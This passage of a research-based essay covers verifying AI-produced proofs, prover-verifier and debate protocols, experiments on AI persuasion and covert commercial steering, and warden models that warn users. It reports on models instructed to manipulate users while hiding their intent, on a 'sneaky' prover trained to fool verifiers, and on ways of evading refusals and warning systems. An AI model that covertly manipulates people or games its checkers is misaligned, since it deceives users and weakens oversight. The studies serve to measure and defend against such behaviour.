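For other results, it is harder to check that the formal statement matches the claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and about 290 of the results came with Lean code. Xena found that in around 38 of those cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so. A recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Buzzard had met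 nobody who claimed to have checked all the relevant ones carefully.

A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the explanation beside it is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a bad argument for a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When asked to put this argument into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors instead and returned a valid proof. Bastounis and colleagues found subtler mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up. One written estimate needs four extra derivatives, while its closest counterpart in Lean needs five. They say the Lean code can't show that the written proof is right,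 though they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Anyone who wants to reuse that estimate has to check it separately.

### Can the checker be fooled?

Kernels can have bugs, like any other software. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the two programs had unrelated bugs, and Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after they received a report.

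Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) took the episode as evidence against independent checkers, and its author knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel missed. De Moura, Lean's creator, took it as evidence for them, because fooling both programs required two distinct bugs and nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. His reading seems fairer, but the fix doesn't protect users who forget to update.

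Lean's developers have since added a checker called con-leche. Claude wrote it under close human supervision, together with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the design. The checking isn't circular, even though Claude wrote both a proof and its checker, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, and both that kernel and nanoda also accepted the Riemann proof. A compiler bug could still cause errors, so the developers also made a version of con-leche in another programming language. For now, the danger of a model cheating by exploiting a bug looks small. Breitner (2026), who supervised con-leche's development, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to.

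### What an outsider needs

Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that compiling the original proof took 21 hours on a large rented server. Outsiders could skip that step by downloading an exported copy from Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT. The standard check of that copy needs roughly 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk space. The quickest check needs about 50 GB of memory and took under four minutes on a machine running 64 threads. A university has such computers, but most households don't.

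Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, mostly removed the hardware barrier by rewriting the proof as a shorter version of about 76,000 lines. An ordinary machine with 12 processor cores and 24 GB of memory can build it in one to two hours if Mathlib is already installed. Rubinstein (2026) then ran a more thorough check, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, in which six kernels accepted the shorter version after five hours.

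Volunteers had tried to shorten the proof, but Jay reports that automated tools could remove at most about 8% of the code and that the trimmed version never compiled. Outsiders could therefore verify the long proof, but they depended on the better equipped party to make it easy to verify. Buzzard also needed help with Anthropic's earlier Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem. His computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the proof only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB.

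Running the check takes a few typed commands, which Sutherland lists, but a person needs to be able to read Lean and know some number theory to understand the statement. Although they are outsiders, Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, one of the author's own tools. This reliance is less of a concern because they published their logs and dozens of people reproduced the same exported file.

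People can know that a theorem is true without understanding its proof. By November 22, Rubinstein's working guide, written with three companies' AI tools, was 265 pages long, but it still relied on thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proved outright.

### Training a model to be checkable

People ask most of their questions in ordinary language, and proof-checking software can't verify answers written that way. Training a model only to get right answers can also make its explanations harder to follow. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed this with grade-school mathematics. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. As training made the model more accurate, the contractors became slower and less accurate, and late in training many of the solutions were almost unintelligible.

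Kirchner and colleagues responded with a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Then the prover trains in two roles, earning rewards for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The next verifier learns from both kinds of solution. Ideally, the verifier ends up rejecting every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind can devise and accepting all of the helpful prover's solutions, which are all correct.

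Over the rounds of training, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately, even though the training had used no human judgments. The helpful prover also got better at mathematics. The contractors became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The method therefore produces one model that explains clearly and another that is skilled at deception, and whoever runs the training has both.

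A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power was strong enough, but training became unstable with a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover also worked poorly, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues caution that poorly chosen settings could explain both failures. The result is still encouraging for people with small models, because a wide gap in computing power did not by itself prevent checking.

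Making answers checkable reduced accuracy. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report 60% accuracy for the checkable model, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct. Someone who accepts every answer from the more accurate model is wrong 20% of the time. To get the same error rate from the checkable model, she has to reject 62.5% of its wrong answers and none of its right ones. Out of every 100 answers, she then accepts 60 right and 15 wrong, which is still 20 fewer right answers than the other model gives. When the author is honest and the stakes are low, the more accurate model is probably the better choice.

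Kim and Lee avoided most of this loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the "translator", rewrites the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for their version of the ordinary game. They used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. In both studies, the verifier is trained against one family of provers. This matters for unequal access because a fraudster with a different model may have tricks that weren't in the verifier's training.

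### Debates with a guarantee

Theorists have also looked for forms of debate that an honest side can win against a far stronger opponent. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and others proposed one called doubly-efficient debate. According to Elasky and colleagues, the honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation (one that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size), and a dishonest debater gains nothing even from exponential resources.

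For example, two debaters might argue before a judge about the total of a ledger with a million entries. One announces a total and writes out every running total. If the announced total is false, some running total must be the first wrong one. The opponent adds up the ledger, finds that line and points to it, and the judge checks a single addition. The honest side has to do a million additions, but extra computing power can't make the dishonest side's wrong addition correct.

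The guarantee depends on a step-by-step procedure like this, which the honest debater can carry out in full and whose steps the judge can assess correctly. If the steps require human judgments that vary, small errors in those judgments must also not change the conclusion. The weaker party's model doesn't need to match the other side's, but it does need to be strong enough to follow the whole procedure.

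Many real arguments offer no such procedure, which a dishonest debater can exploit by splitting a false claim into 1,000 plausible subclaims. At least one of them is false, but even the dishonest debater may not know which. The honest opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to find the flaw. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. If only one subclaim is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Freivalds' test avoids this problem because each round mixes all the entries together, so a round detects one wrong entry among a million at least half the time. Nobody knows how to mix the steps of an ordinary argument this way. The judge also can't reject all long arguments, because some true claims need them.

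Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and others introduced in 2025, changes the opponent's task. The prover still divides the claim into subclaims, but the opponent, called the estimator, only has to give each one a probability. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim. A prover that can't find the flaw in its own argument can't tell which estimates to challenge, so hiding the flaw from everyone no longer helps it.

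This works only for arguments that are stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the verdict. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold is not stable. If the estimator gives each step a probability of 99.9% and the judge multiplies them, the conclusion's probability is only 37%, even if every step is true. The guarantee is also weaker for someone with a poor model. It covers an honest debater with computing power comparable to its opponent's, whereas in doubly-efficient debate an honest debater can win even if its opponent has vastly more. Both results are theorems about idealised debaters, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether even their simpler debates would help with questions that no program can check.

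### Where certificates run out

Software is the most promising area outside mathematics. Langley (2026) points out in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement to be proved about a program is right, it mainly matters that a proof exists, not what is in it. Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. The engineers of seL4, a core component for operating systems, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. AI models can now do much of this work. A small shop might therefore ask its supplier to prove that a payment program never charges a customer twice. The shop would still need to notice that this proof does not show whether the program leaks card numbers.

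Advice is harder to certify because it depends on what a person wants and on facts about her life that no formal statement contains. A model can prove that one loan costs €3,000 less than another, but not that she should borrow. If an adviser says that house prices have a 70% chance of falling, neither outcome shows that the forecast was wrong. Only a long record of forecasts can show that, and the first buyer has to decide before the record exists. In a negotiation, a buyer can't confirm "this is my best offer" by calculation, because it is a claim about the other side's intentions.

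Another difficulty is that true statements can mislead by omission. A house seller could attach a valid certificate to every sentence of a brochure but leave out the damp in the cellar, and the buyer can check only the statements she receives.

She also depends on the seller to provide the certificates. Anthropic wanted mathematicians to believe its proof, so it had a good reason to publish the files and then shorten them. A landlord with a one-sided lease has no such reason, even where a certificate would be easy to produce. His tenant can ask for a calculation she can repeat or the exact text of the law he relies on, and she can treat a refusal as a warning if she can walk away from the lease.

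## Persuasion and fraud when one side has the stronger model

People who chat with an AI model often don't know when its messages are meant to persuade them, whereas a buyer who asks a seller for a certificate knows that the seller wants something from her. The added danger from a stronger model depends on whether it persuades more people than a weaker one, whether its targets notice, and whether noticing protects them.

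### What makes a model persuasive

The largest study of this is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds, and then rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the conversations averaged nine minutes. In the average condition, participants ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than people who had no persuasive conversation.

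Larger models persuaded more people, but not by much. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training went with 1.59 more points. If one model had C₁ of computing power and another had C₂, the expected difference is

1.59 × log₁₀(C₁/C₂).

A hundredfold advantage in computing power therefore adds about 3.2 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed the post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves. By the formula, a developer would need about 160 times as much computing power to gain 3.5 points from size alone. The formula may even overstate the effect of size, since the relationship between size and persuasiveness was close to zero among models that commercial developers had post-trained in their own ways.

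Post-training specifically for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive. The most successful method used a second model to predict how persuasive each of several possible replies would be and choose the best. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B, which can run on a laptop, moved people by about 9 points instead of about 6, matching the older GPT-4o. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than models told only to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the person it was trying to persuade added less than half a point on average.

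Being able to retrain a model may therefore matter more than having the largest one. This may help small organisations less than it seems to, because the laptop model relied on expensive help from a version of GPT-4o, which chose its replies. That version had been trained on 56,283 conversations for which the researchers knew how far each person's opinion had moved. A company with millions of users could collect such data much more easily than a tenants' association could.

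More persuasive conversations were also harder to check. Models persuaded more when they made more factual claims, by about 0.3 points per claim, but the claims were less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors seem to be a by-product, because telling a model to invent facts produced more false claims without persuading more people. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions averaged 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. That is between six and seven false claims per conversation instead of about one, and about four times as many claims to check.

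Later comparisons suggest that models have become more persuasive, though the differences between current ones are modest. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found Claude 3.7 Sonnet no more persuasive than a campaign video lasting under a minute. In a similar comparison, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found newer models more persuasive than videos. On whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, conversations with the models raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video. Individual models' effects ranged from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. An instruction that makes one model more persuasive can fail with another. Telling the model to use information was very effective in the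 British experiments, but it lowered GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

### Models against paid persuaders

A party without AI may still have talented people. Earlier comparisons of human and AI persuaders gave conflicting results, which *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributed largely to differences in context. To give the humans a strong chance in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited professional fundraisers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and had paid time to research them, and the top performers could win £1,000.

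| Persuader | Change in attitudes, points | Points behind AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

A separate experiment tested the coaching, which let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They made more factual claims afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness could be due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated persuasive effect above the AI average.

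The AI's advantage over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly a debater's speed and length. Its replies normally ran to 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Someone an AI is trying to persuade might get some of the same protection by insisting on short answers and taking time over each, although nobody in the study tried this.

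Most of the effect had worn off among people who answered again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. A lasting change in someone's opinions would probably take repeated conversations, but a temporary change can be enough to win a vote or a sale.

### Persuasion in everyday use

People in these experiments were paid to discuss a topic the researchers chose. Ordinary users choose their own topics, and Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) show that this difference matters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 people used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some users had a version secretly instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever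 the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

The secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point in a vote. Another group used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The chatbot usually had no natural chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its targets never saw a mention, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions about the economy. The mentions were also weak. People who had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as others were no more persuaded, perhaps because a typical mention was only 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

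The models were more persuasive in a separate test, where one conversation about basic income shifted opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, and by 0.82 with the newer Claude Sonnet 5. A stronger model can therefore have an advantage in a conversation about the issue, but this helps a company little when its users are asking about something else, such as what to cook for dinner. Velez and colleagues also held their chatbot back to avoid arousing suspicion, and they did not retrain it for persuasion. A determined company could go further, at a greater risk of discovery.

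### Whether people notice

A chatbot has more chances to persuade people when they are shopping, because they have come for a recommendation. In the experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people who read e-books each chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used ordinary search, and others used a chatbot running on one of five frontier models.

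| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

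Most people scored zero on detection accuracy, which is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias received a zero. When the chatbot was told to persuade, only 22.3% of shoppers reported any bias, although those who did usually named the right books.

When the chatbot was told to hide its intentions, it lost about half of its advantage over search, and only 14.6% of the shoppers using it reported bias. That is hardly more than the false-alarm rate among people using search. The published figures imply that about 12% of them reported bias, and those who did were mostly wrong about which books the shop was promoting.

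The sales technique helps explain why so few people noticed. Shoppers most often chose sponsored books when the chatbot added caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. A dull description of a book she would have loved gives a shopper no false statement to check.

Salvi and colleagues found no significant difference between the five models, which included the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 as well as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They could easily have missed a difference of ten points, because they had only about 80 people per model in each version of the shop. Still, a shop evidently doesn't need the best available model to steer its customers.

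The harm to these shoppers was small. The sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, because the researchers picked them at random. Shoppers who had used the persuasive chatbot were as willing as the others to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. When they learned what had happened, about 5 in 100 switched to the dollar. A chatbot that used the same technique to sell loans could do much more harm.

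Manipulation that no individual notices may still be detectable in data from many people. Users rated Velez and colleagues' secretly persuasive chatbot only 0.13 points higher than the ordinary one on a five-point scale of whether it was trying to persuade them. That difference was too small for any one user to base a complaint on, but it was statistically detectable among about 2,000 users. An outside organisation that regularly surveyed customers, or sent a chatbot the same questions every week, might catch a change that no customer had noticed.

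### Whether noticing helps

An older experiment suggests that noticing an assistant's bias is not enough to resist it. In Werner, Soraperra and colleagues' *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), 528 people talked to a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels and said which they would buy. The assistant had instructions to favour one of the novels. About 61% of participants realised this, far more than in the e-book shop, probably because the researchers had told everybody that the assistant worked for a seller with its own preferences.

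Reversing the direction of the steering would have changed the choices of about 36% of participants. People who had noticed the steering were still significantly more likely to choose the promoted book. The effect was somewhat larger among those who hadn't noticed, but the difference could be due to chance.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The researchers asked about steering only after participants had chosen, so some may have recognised it only when asked, too late to resist. Following a biased assistant's advice also isn't always a mistake. The novels had similar prices and ratings, so a participant who recognised the sales pitch could still have wanted the book.

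In a similar political example from Velez and colleagues, people rated the open conversation 1.55 standard deviations higher than a neutral chat as an attempt to persuade them. It still shifted their views ten times as much as the secret version did.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) mainly tests a tool that warns users. Of its 150 participants, 80% flagged none of the manipulative messages in their conversations. People who were better at recognising misinformation flagged more of these messages but followed the chatbot's recommendations just as often. Participants flagged flattery only 4% of the time and followed 77% of the recommendations that came with it.

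Warning people that an AI may try to persuade them seems to reduce its influence. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, gave some people a short notice before a political conversation with an AI. The notice explained that developers or users can instruct a model to persuade, and that the model may then present information selectively. Among 3,208 Americans, it reduced the change in people's views by 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%). Also telling people which side the model would argue for made no significant difference. People's general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

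What the notice discloses also matters. In a British experiment with 1,500 people and GPT-5.6 Terra, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) note that labelling messages only as AI-generated, which identifies their source but not their intent, has not been found to reduce persuasion.

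The warning in the e-book shop disclosed the intent, but it lowered the share of people choosing sponsored books by only 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Even at the favourable end of the margin of error, it removed less than a third of the chatbot's effect. One explanation is that people have political opinions to fall back on, while shoppers choosing among unfamiliar books have little to go on except the chatbot's descriptions. The warning also told shoppers that the chatbot would promote some books, but perhaps not that it would talk down the others.

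A rough calculation shows why early warnings matter more than alertness. If a share n of people notice the persuasion, and noticing removes a share r of its effect on them, then the effect that remains is

1 − n × r.

If 22% of people notice for themselves, and this reduces the effect as much as Orchinik and Rand's notice does, about 89% of the effect remains. If everyone gets the notice, 52% remains. Both figures combine results from different settings, so they are only illustrations.

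### From persuasion to fraud

The closest these experiments came to real fraud was a test in which Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by less than 7 pence. The charity was real, but donors could not have confirmed that from the conversation alone, and a fake appeal could use the same arguments. People would presumably be more careful with larger sums.

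The listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). People felt just as well informed by false claims as by true ones.

Safeguards in commercial models may stop some fraud. The chatbots in Chen and colleagues' first experiment agreed to every request to persuade, but arguing about the minimum wage is legal, and developers have much stronger reasons to make models refuse to help with scams. But someone who retrains an open-weight model can avoid these refusals, and the results for the laptop model in the 2025 experiments suggest they can do so without giving up much persuasive power.

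A fraudster can gain more by reaching more people than by being more convincing. His expected number of victims is the number of people he reaches multiplied by his success rate. To take invented numbers, if his weak model deceives 1 person in 100 and reaches 10,000, he will have 100 victims. With a model three times as convincing that reaches only 1,000 people, he would have 30. Making models better for everyone might therefore increase fraud less than making them cheaper. Velez and colleagues' users were protected because there were few openings for persuasion. A fraudster's targets would not have that protection because he chooses the subject, though they can ignore him.

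Recognising that a machine wrote a message is an unreliable defence. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its replies, people rated it 7.5 points more human on a 100-point scale, though the slower AI was also 4.2 points less persuasive. Speed and length are therefore probably among the signs people use to recognise AI, and whoever runs the model can remove them. A machine-written message also doesn't prove bad intent, now that honest banks and charities use AI too.

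Regular use of AI doesn't clearly protect people from being persuaded by it. In Velez and colleagues' study, the secret persuasion worked better on the heaviest users of the platform, though most such differences between groups could be due to chance. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people with more trust in AI followed more of the manipulative recommendations and reported less awareness of them. But they measured trust after the conversations, so a smooth conversation may have produced the trust. People who can recognise a fake may also still be persuadable, since someone may know at once that a machine wrote an email and still believe what it says.

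All of these conversations took place in writing between strangers. A caller who imitates a daughter's voice exploits a trust that no stranger has, so the results may understate the danger of impersonation. They also don't measure how often her father would recognise the fake. But he doesn't have to recognise it if he hangs up and rings the number he has always used for her, because the fraudster can't change who answers that call, however persuasive the model is. Looking up a charity independently before donating works in the same way.

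### When persuaders compete

Most political campaigns and products face competition. If both sides have persuasive models, their efforts might cancel out. In the simplest case the effects add, so if one side's messages move people by a points and the other's move them by b points in the opposite direction, someone who hears both ends up a − b points from where she started.

On that assumption, the less equipped side could cancel most of the stronger model's persuasive effect without having an equally good model. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the AI moved people by about 12.9 points and elite debaters moved them by 8.3. A voter who heard the AI on one side and a debater on the other would move 4.6 points, about a third as far as if she had heard only the AI.

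None of these studies directly tested a contest between persuaders with unequal models. Each person heard a single persuader, and although Hackenburg and colleagues discuss contests in which one side or both have the best AI, they did not run one. The evidence is therefore indirect. In Velez and colleagues' study, an open conversation shifted both supporters and opponents of basic income, so people can be moved in either direction. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19 claims, hearing two equally strong advisers made people more accurate, while hearing one did not. Engels and colleagues found that stronger debaters did hardly any better than weaker ones before an AI judge, which suggests that a modest gap between rivals might not decide the outcome.

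But a side that makes 12 claims can't answer a rival's 37, and listeners who can't tell true claims from false ones may favour the side that makes more of them. Equal access wouldn't solve every problem, because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, if every campaign depended on the same few models, the companies that build them could influence the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

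Rivals' attempts to persuade someone can cancel out only if that person hears from both sides. A voter hears from several parties in the weeks before an election, but a shopper using one company's chatbot hears about its competitors only from the chatbot. A fraudster has no competitor with a reason to warn his victim, so any warning has to come from her family, her bank or a model of her own.

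## Assistants that warn the person being persuaded

In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, a fixed notice shown before a political conversation cut a model's persuasive effect by about half. A warden, the second model that watches on the user's behalf, instead warns the user during the conversation.

In each round, the other side's model sends the user a message. The warden then reads the conversation so far, but not the other model's private reasoning, and either sends the user a short note that the other side can't see or sends nothing. The user replies, and the next round begins. The warden can't block messages or overrule the user, who makes the final decision.

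### A test with people

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested this arrangement with 120 people, some with a warden and some without. Each person had four conversations with an AI and made a decision in each: which of two candidates to hire, which files to let a coding agent open, which of two business plans to present, and which of three funds to invest in. The AI had a hidden goal in two of the conversations, such as selling the fund with a high broker's fee, and gave honest help in the other two.

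The persuader was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a page of instructions but no special training. The instructions were to speak up about tactics such as false urgency, guilt or pressure that grows after a refusal, and to stay silent about routine requests.

The persuader achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Its success rate fell by 45 percentage points in the investment scenario, 39 with the coding agent and 38 with the business plans. In the hiring scenario it fell by only 19 points, a drop that could be due to chance. One useful warning was that a website project doesn't need access to all of a user's personal files.

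When the AI was honest, however, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 points less often. Some of these errors did little harm, because people who refused to give the coding agent access to a folder usually offered to upload the one file it needed. The errors were more serious in the hiring scenario, where the warden often misclassified an honest discussion of two candidates' strengths as steering, and in the investment scenario, where it treated sound advice about average returns as suspicious.

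The persuader's success rate fell by 54% from its starting level, slightly more than the reduction of about half that Orchinik and Rand achieved with a few sentences of text. The first figure measures decisions and the second measures opinions, and some people would have picked the worse fund without any persuasion. Still, the comparison raises the question of how much it helped for the warden to read the conversation. Wachowiak and colleagues leave open whether people responded to the warden's advice, to the alerts themselves or just to its presence.

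Their simulations, in which AI models played the user, suggest that explaining a risk protects the user more than only announcing it. The persuader's success rate was 23 percentage points lower when the warden explained its concern than when it could only announce a risk. Telling the simulated user to be sceptical also worked well, though several wardens did better.

### Weak wardens and strong persuaders

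The simulations covered 14 scenarios and seven families of models. In each family, the strongest of three models was the persuader and the weakest was the user. Wachowiak and colleagues then tried all three as wardens:

| Warden | Example | Persuader achieved its hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 34.7% |
| Weak (same model as the user) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% |
| Middling | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.8% |
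| Strong (same model as the persuader) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.8% |

The weak warden provided 89% as much protection as the strong one. In a harder test, three of the most successful persuaders faced three of the most easily persuaded models. Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, was one of the two wardens that best balanced stopping the persuader with leaving honest advice alone. This is the most direct experimental evidence against the idea that people with weak models are defenceless.

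This looks very different from checking mathematical answers, where weaker checkers missed most of a stronger model's errors. One likely reason is that a warden often doesn't need to know the right answer, because a guilt trip or a sudden deadline is visible in the text, however clever the persuader is. That would also explain the weaker result in hiring, where a persuader can dwell on one candidate's strengths, as honest advisers also do.

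A persuader that uses no recognisable trick should therefore be harder to catch. The chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop often steered people by describing the alternatives flatly. A warden that reads only the conversation can't tell that a book deserved a warmer description, although one with access to reviews might. Model strength may also matter more for subtle tactics. In tests on older models, *Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 was better at identifying complex persuasion techniques than small open-weight models, which had particular trouble with equivocation and red herrings.

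The figures in the table also may not hold for people. The simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than the human participants did, so a weak warden may have looked more effective than it would be in practice. The human study used two models only a generation apart. Whether a weak warden can protect a person from a much stronger persuader remains untested.

The persuader apparently wasn't told about the warden either. Its published instructions don't mention one, and the simulated users were told never to reveal the private advice. The persuader could plan each message and change its approach when it met resistance, but it had no reason to write messages that would get past a warden. A fraudster who expected a warden could practice on the same model until it gave no warning. He could also tell his victim in advance that security software always objects to this kind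 of offer.

The instructions also limited the persuader to two to four sentences per message. Limits on speed and length removed the AI's advantage over elite debaters, so a persuader that could send long messages full of claims might have done better against the wardens.

However, hiding from a warden would make a persuader less effective. Salvi and colleagues' chatbot swayed far fewer shoppers when instructed to conceal its intentions. A warden might therefore do some good without ever sending a warning, if persuaders have to hold back because they expect a warden to be present.

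### Detecting a hidden goal from the text

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, came closer to testing a persuader that hides its goal. They had 15 models play a company's chat assistant, and sometimes instructed them to push the option they would not otherwise have recommended. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without the instruction, but when told to push the voucher, it cited her tight finances as a reason to take it.

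Detectors then had to pick out the replies that exploited something the customer had disclosed. Guessing would have been right half the time. General-purpose models, the kind that Wachowiak and colleagues used as wardens, averaged only 62% at best without training for the task. Detectors trained for it reached 79% despite being far smaller than a chatbot.

The detectors were trained only on replies from open-weight models with an openly stated sales goal. They still worked on commercial models and on assistants instructed to hide the goal. They did less well on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training. A small detector could therefore be a cheap defence for people without a strong model, as long as somebody trains it on a wide range of cases and shares it.

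The companies' choice of model also matters, because a model that declines to manipulate customers protects even those who have no warden. Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's option when told to. The Gemini models did so in about nine out of ten replies, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in at most 2.1%.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) suggests that better warnings could greatly reduce a manipulative chatbot's influence. In the experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. Some participants saw labels on the manipulative replies and could open an explanation of the tactic and the motive behind it. On a 100-point scale, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the labels and 3.3 points with them, a reduction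 of 78%.

But the labels came from the chatbot's own plan, written before each reply, and a real manipulator would not reveal such a plan. Smith and colleagues also tried having a separate model label the replies from the text alone. Its labels matched those of two human annotators little more often than chance, and the annotators agreed only moderately with each other. The 78% is therefore closer to what a nearly perfect detector could achieve than to what a user could expect today.

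### Resisting without recognising

AI Watchdog, a tool that Poonsiriwong and colleagues built, puts a cartoon dog beside the chat window. The dog barks when the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B detects one of five kinds of manipulation, including flattery and bias towards a brand. The user then sees a note with the suspected kind of manipulation and a prompt to think again.

The 150 participants, in five groups of 30, used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot was instructed to try to manipulate each of them ten times, for example by praising a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. People without any help followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations, while those who got warnings they could dismiss followed 53.7%. Half of the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got these warnings.

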